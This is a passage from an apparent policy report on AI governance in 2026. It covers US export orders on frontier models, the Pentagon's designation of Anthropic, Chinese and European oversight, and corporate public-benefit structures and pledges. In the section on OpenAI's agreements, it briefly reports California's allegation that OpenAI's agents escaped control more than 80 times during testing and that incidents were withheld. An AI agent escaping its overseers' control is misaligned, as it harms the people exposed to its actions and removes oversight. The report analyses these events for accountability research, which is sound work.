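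The legal basis was also unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, whereas the order covered all foreign nationals. Under export law, showing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if doing so "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival might ask millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favorable to the government and found its authority plausible but the facts unclear.

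A court would normally settle such a dispute, but the export statute exempts most decisions from the general law that people use to challenge federal agencies. That leaves narrower arguments, such as constitutional ones. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Fable 5 was back eight days later, 19 days after the order, so an order can do most of its damage before a judge considers the case.

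Congress learned a little more in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The terms of Fable 5's return were negotiated privately. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. Nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

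Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that these events amount to licensing in practice, even though no single step created a licence. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, which a company could hardly treat as optional after what had happened to Anthropic. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

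Outsiders cannot tell whether the government is acting out of caution or favouritism. Conner gives the hypothetical example of a president who secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic one, though he offers no evidence that this has happened. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and early caution about a model that is good at hacking may well be wise. OpenAI could also reply that it agreed freely. But the arrangement is arguably less fair than the word "licensing" suggests, since a person who applies for a driving licence knows what the test covers and can appeal.

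Conner wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possible congressional override. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a review agency that would have to produce an independently validated finding, and orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. Such rules would let a government act within hours in an emergency, but would then require it to justify the restriction or end it.

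### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic had refused to drop its objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation unlawful. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label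 Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand, but they reach opposite conclusions about whether the government had a real security reason. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and bar its use in defence work. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

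The Pentagon may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, but the label also restricts what contractors use. The majority has an argument for that restriction, since a contractor's software may end up in a weapon. But Henderson's distinction between open refusal and hidden sabotage is important because, without it, any supplier that states its limits honestly risks the same label.

| Check | Testing framework | Order of 12 June | Pentagon designation |
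|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No | No | Only the statutes |
| Reasons | None published | Broad ones, in a private letter | Yes, argued in court |
| Appeal to a court | The executive order creates no right | Another company sued, but Fable 5 was back within 19 days | Two rulings |
| Legislative scrutiny | A letter from senators | Questions at a House hearing | The law requires notice to committees |
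| Independent audit | None known | None known | None known |
| Press and civil society | Freedom-of-information lawsuit | Bloomberg published the letter | Outside groups filed briefs |

The Pentagon case was the harshest of the three towards Anthropic and also the one in which the government was most accountable. The government had to defend its reasons in public, and one judge rejected them. EFF, an American civil-liberties group that filed a brief in support of Anthropic, estimates that the sanctions would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars if a court had not intervened.

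### Party control and public drafts in China

China handled its export controls better in one respect. The two ministries published their October 2026 list of technologies as a draft, so companies could see the proposed restrictions before any took effect. The approvals were less open, because other companies could learn that DeepSeek and MiniMax had passed but not why.

A company's right of appeal will depend on which law the final controls are based on. China's general rules on technology exports allow a company that is refused permission to ask for administrative reconsideration or go to court. Under the Export Control Law of 2020, the company can ask only for reconsideration, and the result is final.

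Going to court may not help much. Chinese courts hear many cases against government agencies, and citizens win some of them, but Communist Party committees supervise the courts. In 2017 the president of the Supreme People's Court publicly rejected judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea. The CAC and the office of a Party commission are the same body under two names. A developer that needs the CAC's approval for a new chatbot has another reason not to sue the agency over a past decision.

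Published criteria also protect companies less when the criteria are political. The standard behind the CAC's security assessment is public, but it lists subversion of state power as a risk, and officials decide what that means. If Larkspur's chatbot gave an accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, the company could not defend the answer by showing that it was true.

Public consultation has changed the rules on AI. The CAC's draft rules on generative AI, published in April 2023, would have given providers three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content, and required them to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, published three months later, dropped the deadline, required only measures to improve accuracy, and exempted research that does not reach the public. These changes mainly helped developers. Users had less influence,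 partly because few organisations represent them. Most charities need an official sponsor before they can register, and foreign ones come under the police ministry. A Chinese counterpart of Protect Democracy would struggle to register, and would find it even harder to sue the Party. Individuals have been able to request government documents since 2008, but this right does not extend to Party bodies.

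China's state auditor publishes cases of ministries misspending money. It reports to the government and to a Party commission led by Xi Jinping, so it is better placed to catch officials who disobey the leadership than to question the leadership's AI policy.

### Courts, auditors and committees in Europe

The EU's institutions check one another's power. The Commission could not postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules by itself, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree. Parliament can also dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, though it has never done so.

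EU courts protect developers against too much enforcement better than they protect the public against too little. If the Commission fined Larkspur, the company could go to the General Court and then to the Court of Justice. Judges may cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act. They do overrule the Commission. In September 2024, the General Court annulled a €1.49 billion competition fine against Google. If the AI Office decided to do nothing about Larkspur, the hospital's patients would find it much harder to challenge that decision in court. People challenging an EU decision that is not addressed to them normally have to show that it concerns them directly and individually, and thousands of patients in the same position would probably fail.

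The European Ombudsman partly fills the gap, since she can investigate the Commission's conduct without anyone having to prove individual harm. In November 2025 she found maladministration in how the Commission prepared several urgent proposals, including one to cut companies' sustainability duties. She can't cancel a law, so she relies on public embarrassment and on Parliament to give her findings effect. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, an audit office despite its name, examined EU spending on AI. It found that the Commission had coordinated poorly with member states and did not systematically monitor whether the investments achieved their aims.

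British auditors and MPs have published unusually specific findings on AI. In March 2024 the National Audit Office reported that 37% of the 87 government bodies that answered its autumn 2023 survey had deployed AI. Departments are supposed to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in a March 2025 follow-up that only 33 records had appeared by January. The Commons science committee was concerned by reports that some developers had not given AISI early access to their models, and had already asked the government to name any company that refused. Ministers must reply to such reports but need not accept their recommendations.

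### When the state owns the developer

In the United Arab Emirates, the Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute builds the Falcon models and has published the weights of many of them. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42, the country's best-known AI company. The people who would have to question these developers therefore work for, or are related to, the people who run them. The federal assembly has 40 members, half appointed and half elected, and its role is advisory.

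Such developers may still be accountable to a ruler, who can quickly dismiss a manager, which no European regulator can do. But if Falcon helped criminals break into a hospital, the patients would have to rely on the state's willingness to investigate itself.

A publicly owned AI system can still be held to account. Two Swiss universities and a national computing centre developed Apertus with public money, and Switzerland's elected parliament, federal audit office and press can ask how they spent it.

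### One national project

Some people want the state to take over frontier AI, or at least to gather it in one place. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. One advantage is that a single site is easier to guard than five companies. Another is that Larkspur's testers could have four months instead of four days, because no rival would be about to launch. Voters can also remove a government, but not a company's shareholders.

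The main objection to a single national project is that it would concentrate power. Today, an official who wants to use AI improperly, say to spy on the opposition, needs a company to cooperate, and the company can refuse, sue or talk to the press. In a single project, the official could order the staff to do it. The staff would work under secrecy laws, the inspectors would be examining their own employer, and there would be no independent frontier developer to compare the project with. The risk is greater than in earlier state monopolies because a leader who controls the only frontier model may need fewer analysts, soldiers and civil servants, whose refusal to obey has often been the last check.

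The events of 2026 suggest that having several companies provides less protection than this argument assumes, because the government still found suppliers. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but OpenAI signed its own contract a day after the government acted against Anthropic. At Google DeepMind, 600 employees signed a letter urging the company not to give in, but it signed a Pentagon contract anyway, according to thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. The public learned what the dispute was about, though, which might never have happened if the work had been part of a classified project.

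*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, and argues that it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by technology companies or a single state. Several governments watching one another would be a check, but if the machines and staff were all American, the US government could shut its partners out overnight, as it did to every foreign user of Fable 5. For the partnership to be more than a US national project, the allies would need their own inspectors and a vote on releases.

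### Whether AI led by democracies is more accountable

Companies and politicians often say that democracies should lead in AI. OpenAI has called for an export strategy that spreads "democratic AI", according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. One reason people give is that democracies hold their governments to account. This reason holds only if democracies have checks on power, those checks work on AI in practice, and they protect people who are not citizens.

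The first premise is well supported. A Californian judge ruled against the Pentagon, the EU's judges have overruled the Commission, and nobody expects a Chinese court to rule against the Party. The usual objection is that governments can avoid these checks, but having to work around a check still limits what a government can do openly. An essay in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked one. A framework that is voluntary on paper gives judges much less to block.

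The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Litigation over the Pentagon's label worked, and British committees have extracted useful facts. But the American testing framework is still secret, and Commerce withdrew and restored two models without a court ruling on whether it had the power to do so. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank, argues that decisions about who may use frontier models are moving from open politics into national security, where courts and legislatures traditionally defer to the executive. AI also moves faster than these checks, so a hearing held five weeks after an order may improve the next order but can't help the people already affected.

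The third premise is the weakest. The order of 12 June restricted people explicitly because they were foreign, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Christakis replies in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a genuine security concern and was not a weapon aimed at Europe. He may well be right about the motive, but a user in Brazil still had no vote in US elections, no representative in Congress and little hope in court. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

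Foreigners do have some protection. Anyone can file an American freedom-of-information request, and EU data-protection law covers people in the EU whatever their citizenship. The Brazilian would have no more say over China's export controls than over America's, but she could download a Chinese model's weights, and neither government could then switch off her copy. That would give her independence from both governments without making either accountable to her.

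Democratic leadership therefore gives citizens and domestic companies better ways to make their government explain itself. The argument does not yet show that such leadership does much for the rest of the world, where most users of American AI live.

### Whether China leads in AI governance

A rival claim is that China already governs AI best. In 2023 it had binding national rules on generative AI, while the US government relied on voluntary promises. It requires a security assessment before a company releases a chatbot to the public. It also gave notice of its export controls, unlike the United States.

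In reply, thezvi quotes the AI-safety commentator Daniel Eth, who says that the United States now restricts its frontier models more than China restricts its own. thezvi answers that China restricts its models more than the United States did when American models were only as capable as China's are now, and that stronger models need stricter rules. This partly supports the Chinese claim, because it suggests that China began regulating at an earlier stage of development.

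A more serious reply is that a government can control AI companies without being accountable itself. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that China's government can veto which AI products its citizens use and what content those products may produce. It warns that the US government could gain similar power by vetting models before release. If governance means the power to control companies, China has a good claim to lead, at least for services open to the public. But accountability also requires someone who can make those holding that power explain their decisions, and the CAC answers to the Party rather than to the people whose chatbots it censors.

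## Public-benefit commitments made by companies

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe their mission as benefiting humanity, in nearly the same words. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared their legal structures and concluded that all three put their financial interests first whenever these conflict with the mission. If so, it matters whether anyone can hold them to the mission.

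Suppose Larkspur's website says that the company builds AI "for the good of all". Larkspur could delete the sentence tomorrow, and nobody could sue it for doing so. If Larkspur instead signs a contract to give a hospital charity 1% of its profits for ten years, the charity can sue in the first year that the money doesn't arrive.

Five questions distinguish an enforceable promise from a statement of purpose: who made it, who may enforce it, what triggers it, whether the maker can change it alone, and what it has delivered. The contract does well on the first four, except for its trigger. Larkspur owes the charity money only if it makes a profit, so it owes nothing in a year when it spends all its income on computing.

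A company's promise can be firmly worded and still be unenforceable. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He didn't say how much confidence is enough or who could object if the company moved too soon. Investors might sue if they could show that he never meant it, but courts usually treat such general assurances as too vague to support a claim.

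### How a public benefit corporation works

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary corporation.

A Delaware benefit corporation names a specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

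This duty gives directors wide discretion. They meet it if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve of. If Larkspur's board discussed the risk to hospitals but still released the model after four days of testing, because the income would pay for safety research, it would probably have met this duty. The legal form mostly protects directors who want to put the public first from shareholders who would prefer higher profits, and does little to compel other directors to do so.

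The hospital and its patients could not sue, because directors owe them no duty under the statute. Only shareholders can enforce the balance, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At the offer price, Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so 2% would have cost $22 billion. Since the listing, a charity that wanted to test the duty in court could qualify to sue by buying $2 million of shares, though it would still have to prove that the directors had failed to meet the loose standard.

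Delaware also requires the company to send its shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted the benefit, but does not require it to publish the statement or have anyone check it. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* describes the report as annual and public. Many other states require this, but OpenAI's report is annual and public only because the company separately promised California that it would be.

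A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Since 2020, a Delaware benefit corporation has needed the votes of only a simple majority of its shares to do so, down from two-thirds. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, but the public didn't find out until CNBC reported it in August 2025. If a company can end a commitment without telling the public, the commitment is close to a statement of purpose.

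### OpenAI's foundation and its agreements with two states

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In 2024 it proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. To do so, it needed no objection from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

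After a year of negotiation, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. It received about 26% of the new benefit corporation, a stake then worth some $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received roughly 27%, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them, regardless of the size of its stake.

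The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out OpenAI's terms with the state. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, whereas other benefit corporations balance theirs against profit. A safety committee of the foundation can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

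This is far stronger than a mission statement, but the foundation controls the company only "so long as" it holds the Class N shares, and its board may decide to give them up. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of the company's mission. The attorney general cannot veto the change, but could study the plan during that time, at OpenAI's expense, and then ask a court to stop it under charity law.

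Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had campaigned against the plan, counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The non-profit's board did try something like this in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. The episode is better evidence for Weissman's conclusion than the reason he gave, because it suggests that legal control is worth little if the people who build the models won't accept its use.

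The overlap between the two boards makes a repeat less likely. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. The agreements required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who sits only on the foundation's board. It appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics also list contracts with companies in which directors own shares, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras.

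OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax return for 2024, and its critics treat the change as significant. The deletion did not alter the enforceable text, because the agreement with California protects the mission in the non-profit's certificate of incorporation. It may still reflect what the company wants to emphasise.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a better test. The safety committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, and this includes the tests that went wrong. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported that Delaware had served the company with an investigative subpoena. California has sued both OpenAI and the foundation that is supposed to supervise it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable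 Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, it is hard to reconcile with the promise of timely information.

California's stated grounds are unfair competition and public nuisance, which it could use against any business. The agreement may have made the attorney general's staff quicker to ask questions, but the state did not need it in order to sue.

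The OpenAI Foundation has been slow to distribute money. It granted $7.6 million in 2024 and in March 2026 pledged $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The pledge is much larger than the 2024 total but is less than 1% of the foundation's $130 billion stake. American private foundations must normally pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year, which here would be $6.5 billion, but the foundation has filed its taxes as a public charity, which is exempt from that rule. It has also committed $25 billion to health research and other causes without setting a deadline, so there is no date by which to judge whether it has kept that commitment.

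### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no charity above it, but a trust with five trustees holds a single Class T share that elects four of the company's seven directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the arrangement should let them weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but a board majority they had chosen could.

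The Trust's board majority is less secure than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewrite of a CTV News story, reports that the trustees freely choose only three of the seven directors. They nominate a fourth, who needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The other three are elected in a vote in which the seven founders hold 50.1%, through a share of their own. In a dispute between the Trust and the founders, the fourth director, someone acceptable to both, would therefore have the deciding vote.

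According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for its listing, the founders and employees can also overrule the Trust if they act together. The details are hard to check. Before the listing, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement is not public and that one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant. The chief executive broke any tie under the rules at that time.

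Nobody outside the company has a role like the one California's attorney general has with OpenAI. The hospital's patients would have to hope that the trustees, who appoint their own successors, took up their case. The Trust has put directors on the board, but it is not publicly known to have stopped a release or changed a decision about a model. That could mean that the founders and trustees agree or that the Trust is weak, and only an open conflict would show which is true.

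Anthropic has warned investors in a filing that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Shareholders who bought after reading this warning will find it harder to complain if the company holds back a profitable model.

Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that in October 2026 the company also said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, subject to shareholders' approval. At the offer price, 5% of the company's $1.1 trillion value would be $55 billion. The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline it had yet to disclose, so two such rises could take the fund to 9%. Because these additions are at the board's discretion, only the 5% looks like a commitment. The fund would be a company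 that Anthropic wholly owns, and the stake's value to the public depends on spending rules that Anthropic had not published when it made the announcement.

### Pledges by Chinese companies

China's Company Law requires every company to consider the interests of employees, consumers and the wider public, and encourages companies to take part in charity. This duty formally covers more companies than Delaware's public benefit corporation status, which is optional. But the public has no practical way to enforce it, and the effective pressure on companies comes from the Party and the government.

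Charitable giving in China follows the same pattern. The Charity Law of 2016 places charitable work under the Party's leadership. Companies supplied 77% of Chinese donations in 2023, compared with 7% of American ones, according to ChinaTalk. Most of the money goes to established causes such as health and education. An independent body with power over a company and no official sponsor, like Anthropic's Trust, would fit poorly in this system. State shareholdings are not an obvious substitute. In 2023 a fund linked to the CAC took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary and placed a director on its board, but the published purpose was unrelated to sharing the benefits of AI.

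Alibaba made the largest formal promise of the three best-known developers. In September 2021, weeks after Xi Jinping called for "common prosperity", it pledged to spend 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) on that goal by 2025. The plans included investing in technology and supporting small businesses, and Alibaba might have paid for some of this anyway.

DeepSeek has promised much less. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company would not stop releasing its models openly. He could change his mind, but people who have a copy of DeepSeek's R1 model can rely on the licence it was published under, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. In this narrow respect, the licence is a firmer commitment than a mission statement. Z.ai has released models on similar terms.

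In December 2024 all three companies signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance, which cannot penalise a company that ignores them. None of the three is known to have written a public benefit into its charter or given an outside body a say in choosing its directors.

| | OpenAI's agreement with California | Anthropic's Trust | Alibaba's 2021 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | The non-profit | The company, in its charter | The company's management |
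| Who may enforce it | The attorney general, in court | The trustees, by choosing directors | Nobody in law, the Party in practice |
| What triggers it | Safety decisions and changes of control or mission | Board elections | A date, the end of 2025 |
| Can the maker change it alone | No, but the foundation may give up control | Founders and employees together can overrule the trustees | Yes |
| What it has delivered | A second director who sits only on the foundation's board | Board appointments | Spending with no known independent audit |

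### Other legal forms in Europe

Mistral is an ordinary company, but since 2019 French law has allowed companies to become a *société à mission*, or mission-led company, a form with better checks than Delaware's equivalent. Such a company writes social and environmental goals into its statutes and sets up a committee, with at least one employee on it, to monitor progress on them. An independent body must verify that progress, normally every two years. If the company fails, a public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to strip it of the title. This is a mild sanction, but if Mistral took this form, the hospital's patients might at least be able to bring a case.

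British law has a stricter form, the community interest company, which has its own regulator and limits on how much it can pay its owners. These restrictions make it a poor fit for a business that needs billions from investors, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet in any case.

Another European approach is to give employees seats on the board. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must let their employees elect half of the supervisory board, though shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. At Larkspur, an employee representative could have told the board that the testers had only four days. But employees may also own shares or fear for their jobs, and OpenAI's staff used their power in 2023 to bring back the chief executive the non-profit had dismissed.

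Foundation ownership has a longer record. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, owns a little over a quarter of the drug company Novo Nordisk and holds about three-quarters of the votes. As at OpenAI, the foundation has a minority stake but most of the power. In late 2025 it used its votes to replace most of the company's board, which shows that its control is real. But the dispute was about commercial performance, so it does not show whether a foundation would accept a loss for the public's sake. Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that Danish companies with such owners borrowed less, changed managers less often and survived longer than others. Such patience is useful in a company that tests dangerous models, but a patient owner does not necessarily benefit the public.

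### The windfall clause

Most of these arrangements concern who controls a company. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a purely financial commitment, in which an AI developer would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large relative to the world economy. The rate would rise in bands, like an income tax. The table applies the paper's illustrative rates to a world output of $120 trillion a year.

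| Annual profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share given away within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

If *W* is world output and a company's profit *P* falls in the third band, the company pays 0.01 × (0.01*W* − 0.001*W*) + 0.2 × (*P* − 0.01*W*). Suppose Larkspur makes a profit of $2 trillion in a year. It pays $10.8 billion, or 1%, on the $1.08 trillion in the second band and $160 billion, or 20%, on the $800 billion above that. The total is $170.8 billion, about 8.5% of its profit. Alphabet made roughly $132 billion in 2025 and would have paid about $120 million, less than a thousandth of its profit.

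The case for signing early is that the promise has a low expected cost while nobody knows which company will earn the most. If Larkspur sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $2 trillion in some future year, the expected cost for that year is about $171 million. In return, it might gain goodwill from governments and potential hires.

A company that rich might refuse to pay. The sum at stake would justify almost any legal bill, and a government that depended on the company's models might not want to enforce payment. Profit is also easy to reduce. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal, and a company that keeps spending on that scale could become very powerful before it owed anything. A clause based on revenue or share value would be harder to avoid, but it could require payment from a company that was losing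 money.

Others would rely on taxes, which are compulsory, unlike the clause. But a tax mainly helps the country that collects it, while money from the clause could go to any country. Someone would have to decide who receives that money, and neither a company's board nor a panel it appoints has an obvious right to do so.

No leading developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. The closest thing was OpenAI's old profit cap, under which the company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in and the rest would go to the non-profit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with the non-profit's 26% stake.

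Whether this exchange was good for the charity depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. If the caps added up to *C* and payouts totalled *V*, the old non-profit would have received *V* − *C*, while the new foundation gets 0.26*V*. The old arrangement is worth more once *V* exceeds *C* ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times the caps. If the caps came to $1 trillion, payouts of $1.2 trillion would give the foundation $312 billion instead of $200 billion, but payouts of $5 trillion would give it $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. These figures ignore the foundation's right to extra shares and any dilution of its stake by new investors. Even so, the exchange gave the charity more in ordinary success and probably much less in the extreme case that the windfall clause was written for.

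### Whether benefit corporations behave differently

Studies of benefit corporations mostly measure paperwork and investment. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) checked 100 active benefit corporations in states that require a public report and found that fewer than ten had produced one. Most such companies were small and may not have known about the rule, and no authority had made them comply.

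*The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) identified 295 public benefit corporations that together raised more than $2.5 billion from venture capital investors between 2013 and 2019, so the status does not deter all investors. These investors may accept a real commitment to the public, or they may expect the status to cost them nothing.

Parker and colleagues (2019) studied 249 North American companies that had earned B Corp certification, a private label for social and environmental standards, separate from the legal status. Growth slowed for a while after certification, particularly in small and young companies. The slowdown suggests that earning the label takes some effort, but the study did not measure whether anyone outside the companies benefited.

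None of these samples included a frontier developer, so the best evidence on AI companies comes from a handful of cases. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic refused to sign, while OpenAI and Google signed. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware benefit corporations, and Google is an ordinary company. The legal form may have made it easier for Anthropic's directors to turn down the money, but it did not require OpenAI's directors to do so.

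## Public access to AI and shares in its gains

A government that doubts companies' promises can itself spread the benefits of AI. It can pay for computing, fund a model that anyone may use, tax AI companies, buy shares in them or hand out AI tools. All of this takes public money, so an assessor can compare what the government announced with what people have received.

Public computing can also help with verification. Even if Larkspur had published its weights, a university team would still need a rack of GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) to rerun the hacking test, and many universities have none to spare.

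### Public computing in the United States

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, leads it, and other agencies and private companies contribute computing, data and models. It is open to researchers, teachers and students based in the United States, and to some small businesses. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR served about 900 teams and educators in its first two and a half years. The program is still well short of its original ambition. In 2023 an official task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, and it still has no permanent legal status. In 2026 senators reintroduced a bill to give it that status, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

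*The NAIRR Pilot*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, allows a rough estimate of the public share of American computing in 2024. The machines behind the pilot were equivalent to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Meta and Microsoft had reportedly bought more than 150,000 H100s each, and Google and Amazon 50,000 each. The pilot's share of the combined total was 5,000 ÷ 405,000, or 1.2%. The true share was smaller, because the companies also owned other chips and NAIRR projects got only part of the machines' time. One supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5% of the pilot's capacity and was due to close that October, which would reduce the estimated share to below 0.2%.

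CSET also calculated that the pilot had allocated a total of 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to AI projects. Even if one team had used all of it to train a single model, that model would have reached less than a third of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk.

That matters less than it seems, because testing a model takes far less computing than training one. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, the NSF official Ellen Zegura accepts that the agency will be "priced out" of the most powerful systems. She wants researchers to have access to systems one level down, close enough to the frontier that they can develop good ideas further.

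Recent funding has gone more to coordination than to processors. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre in San Diego. The money covers running the resource but not buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. A separate $100 million programme will support up to ten regional hubs with about $10 million each. NSF will spend its part on organisation and training, and expects states, universities, donors and companies to pool the computing.

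NAIRR therefore depends on gifts. NSF announced that one cloud company, Voltage Park, had promised it a million hours on H100 processors. That is generous, but it equals only 114 of them running for a year, and the donor may not repeat it. Demand also exceeds supply. Slides from the NAIRR Pilot show that by early 2025 researchers had made more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects were under way.

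California has delivered less, and its proposed public computing resource, CalCompute, has no processors so far. SB 53 called for a plan for CalCompute, but the state left the project out of its 2026 budget. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that an independent group then formed the planning consortium itself, with the state agency's approval, and is due to report by 1 January. *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026) describes how some of the state's public colleges are setting up their own data centres and alternatives to ChatGPT.

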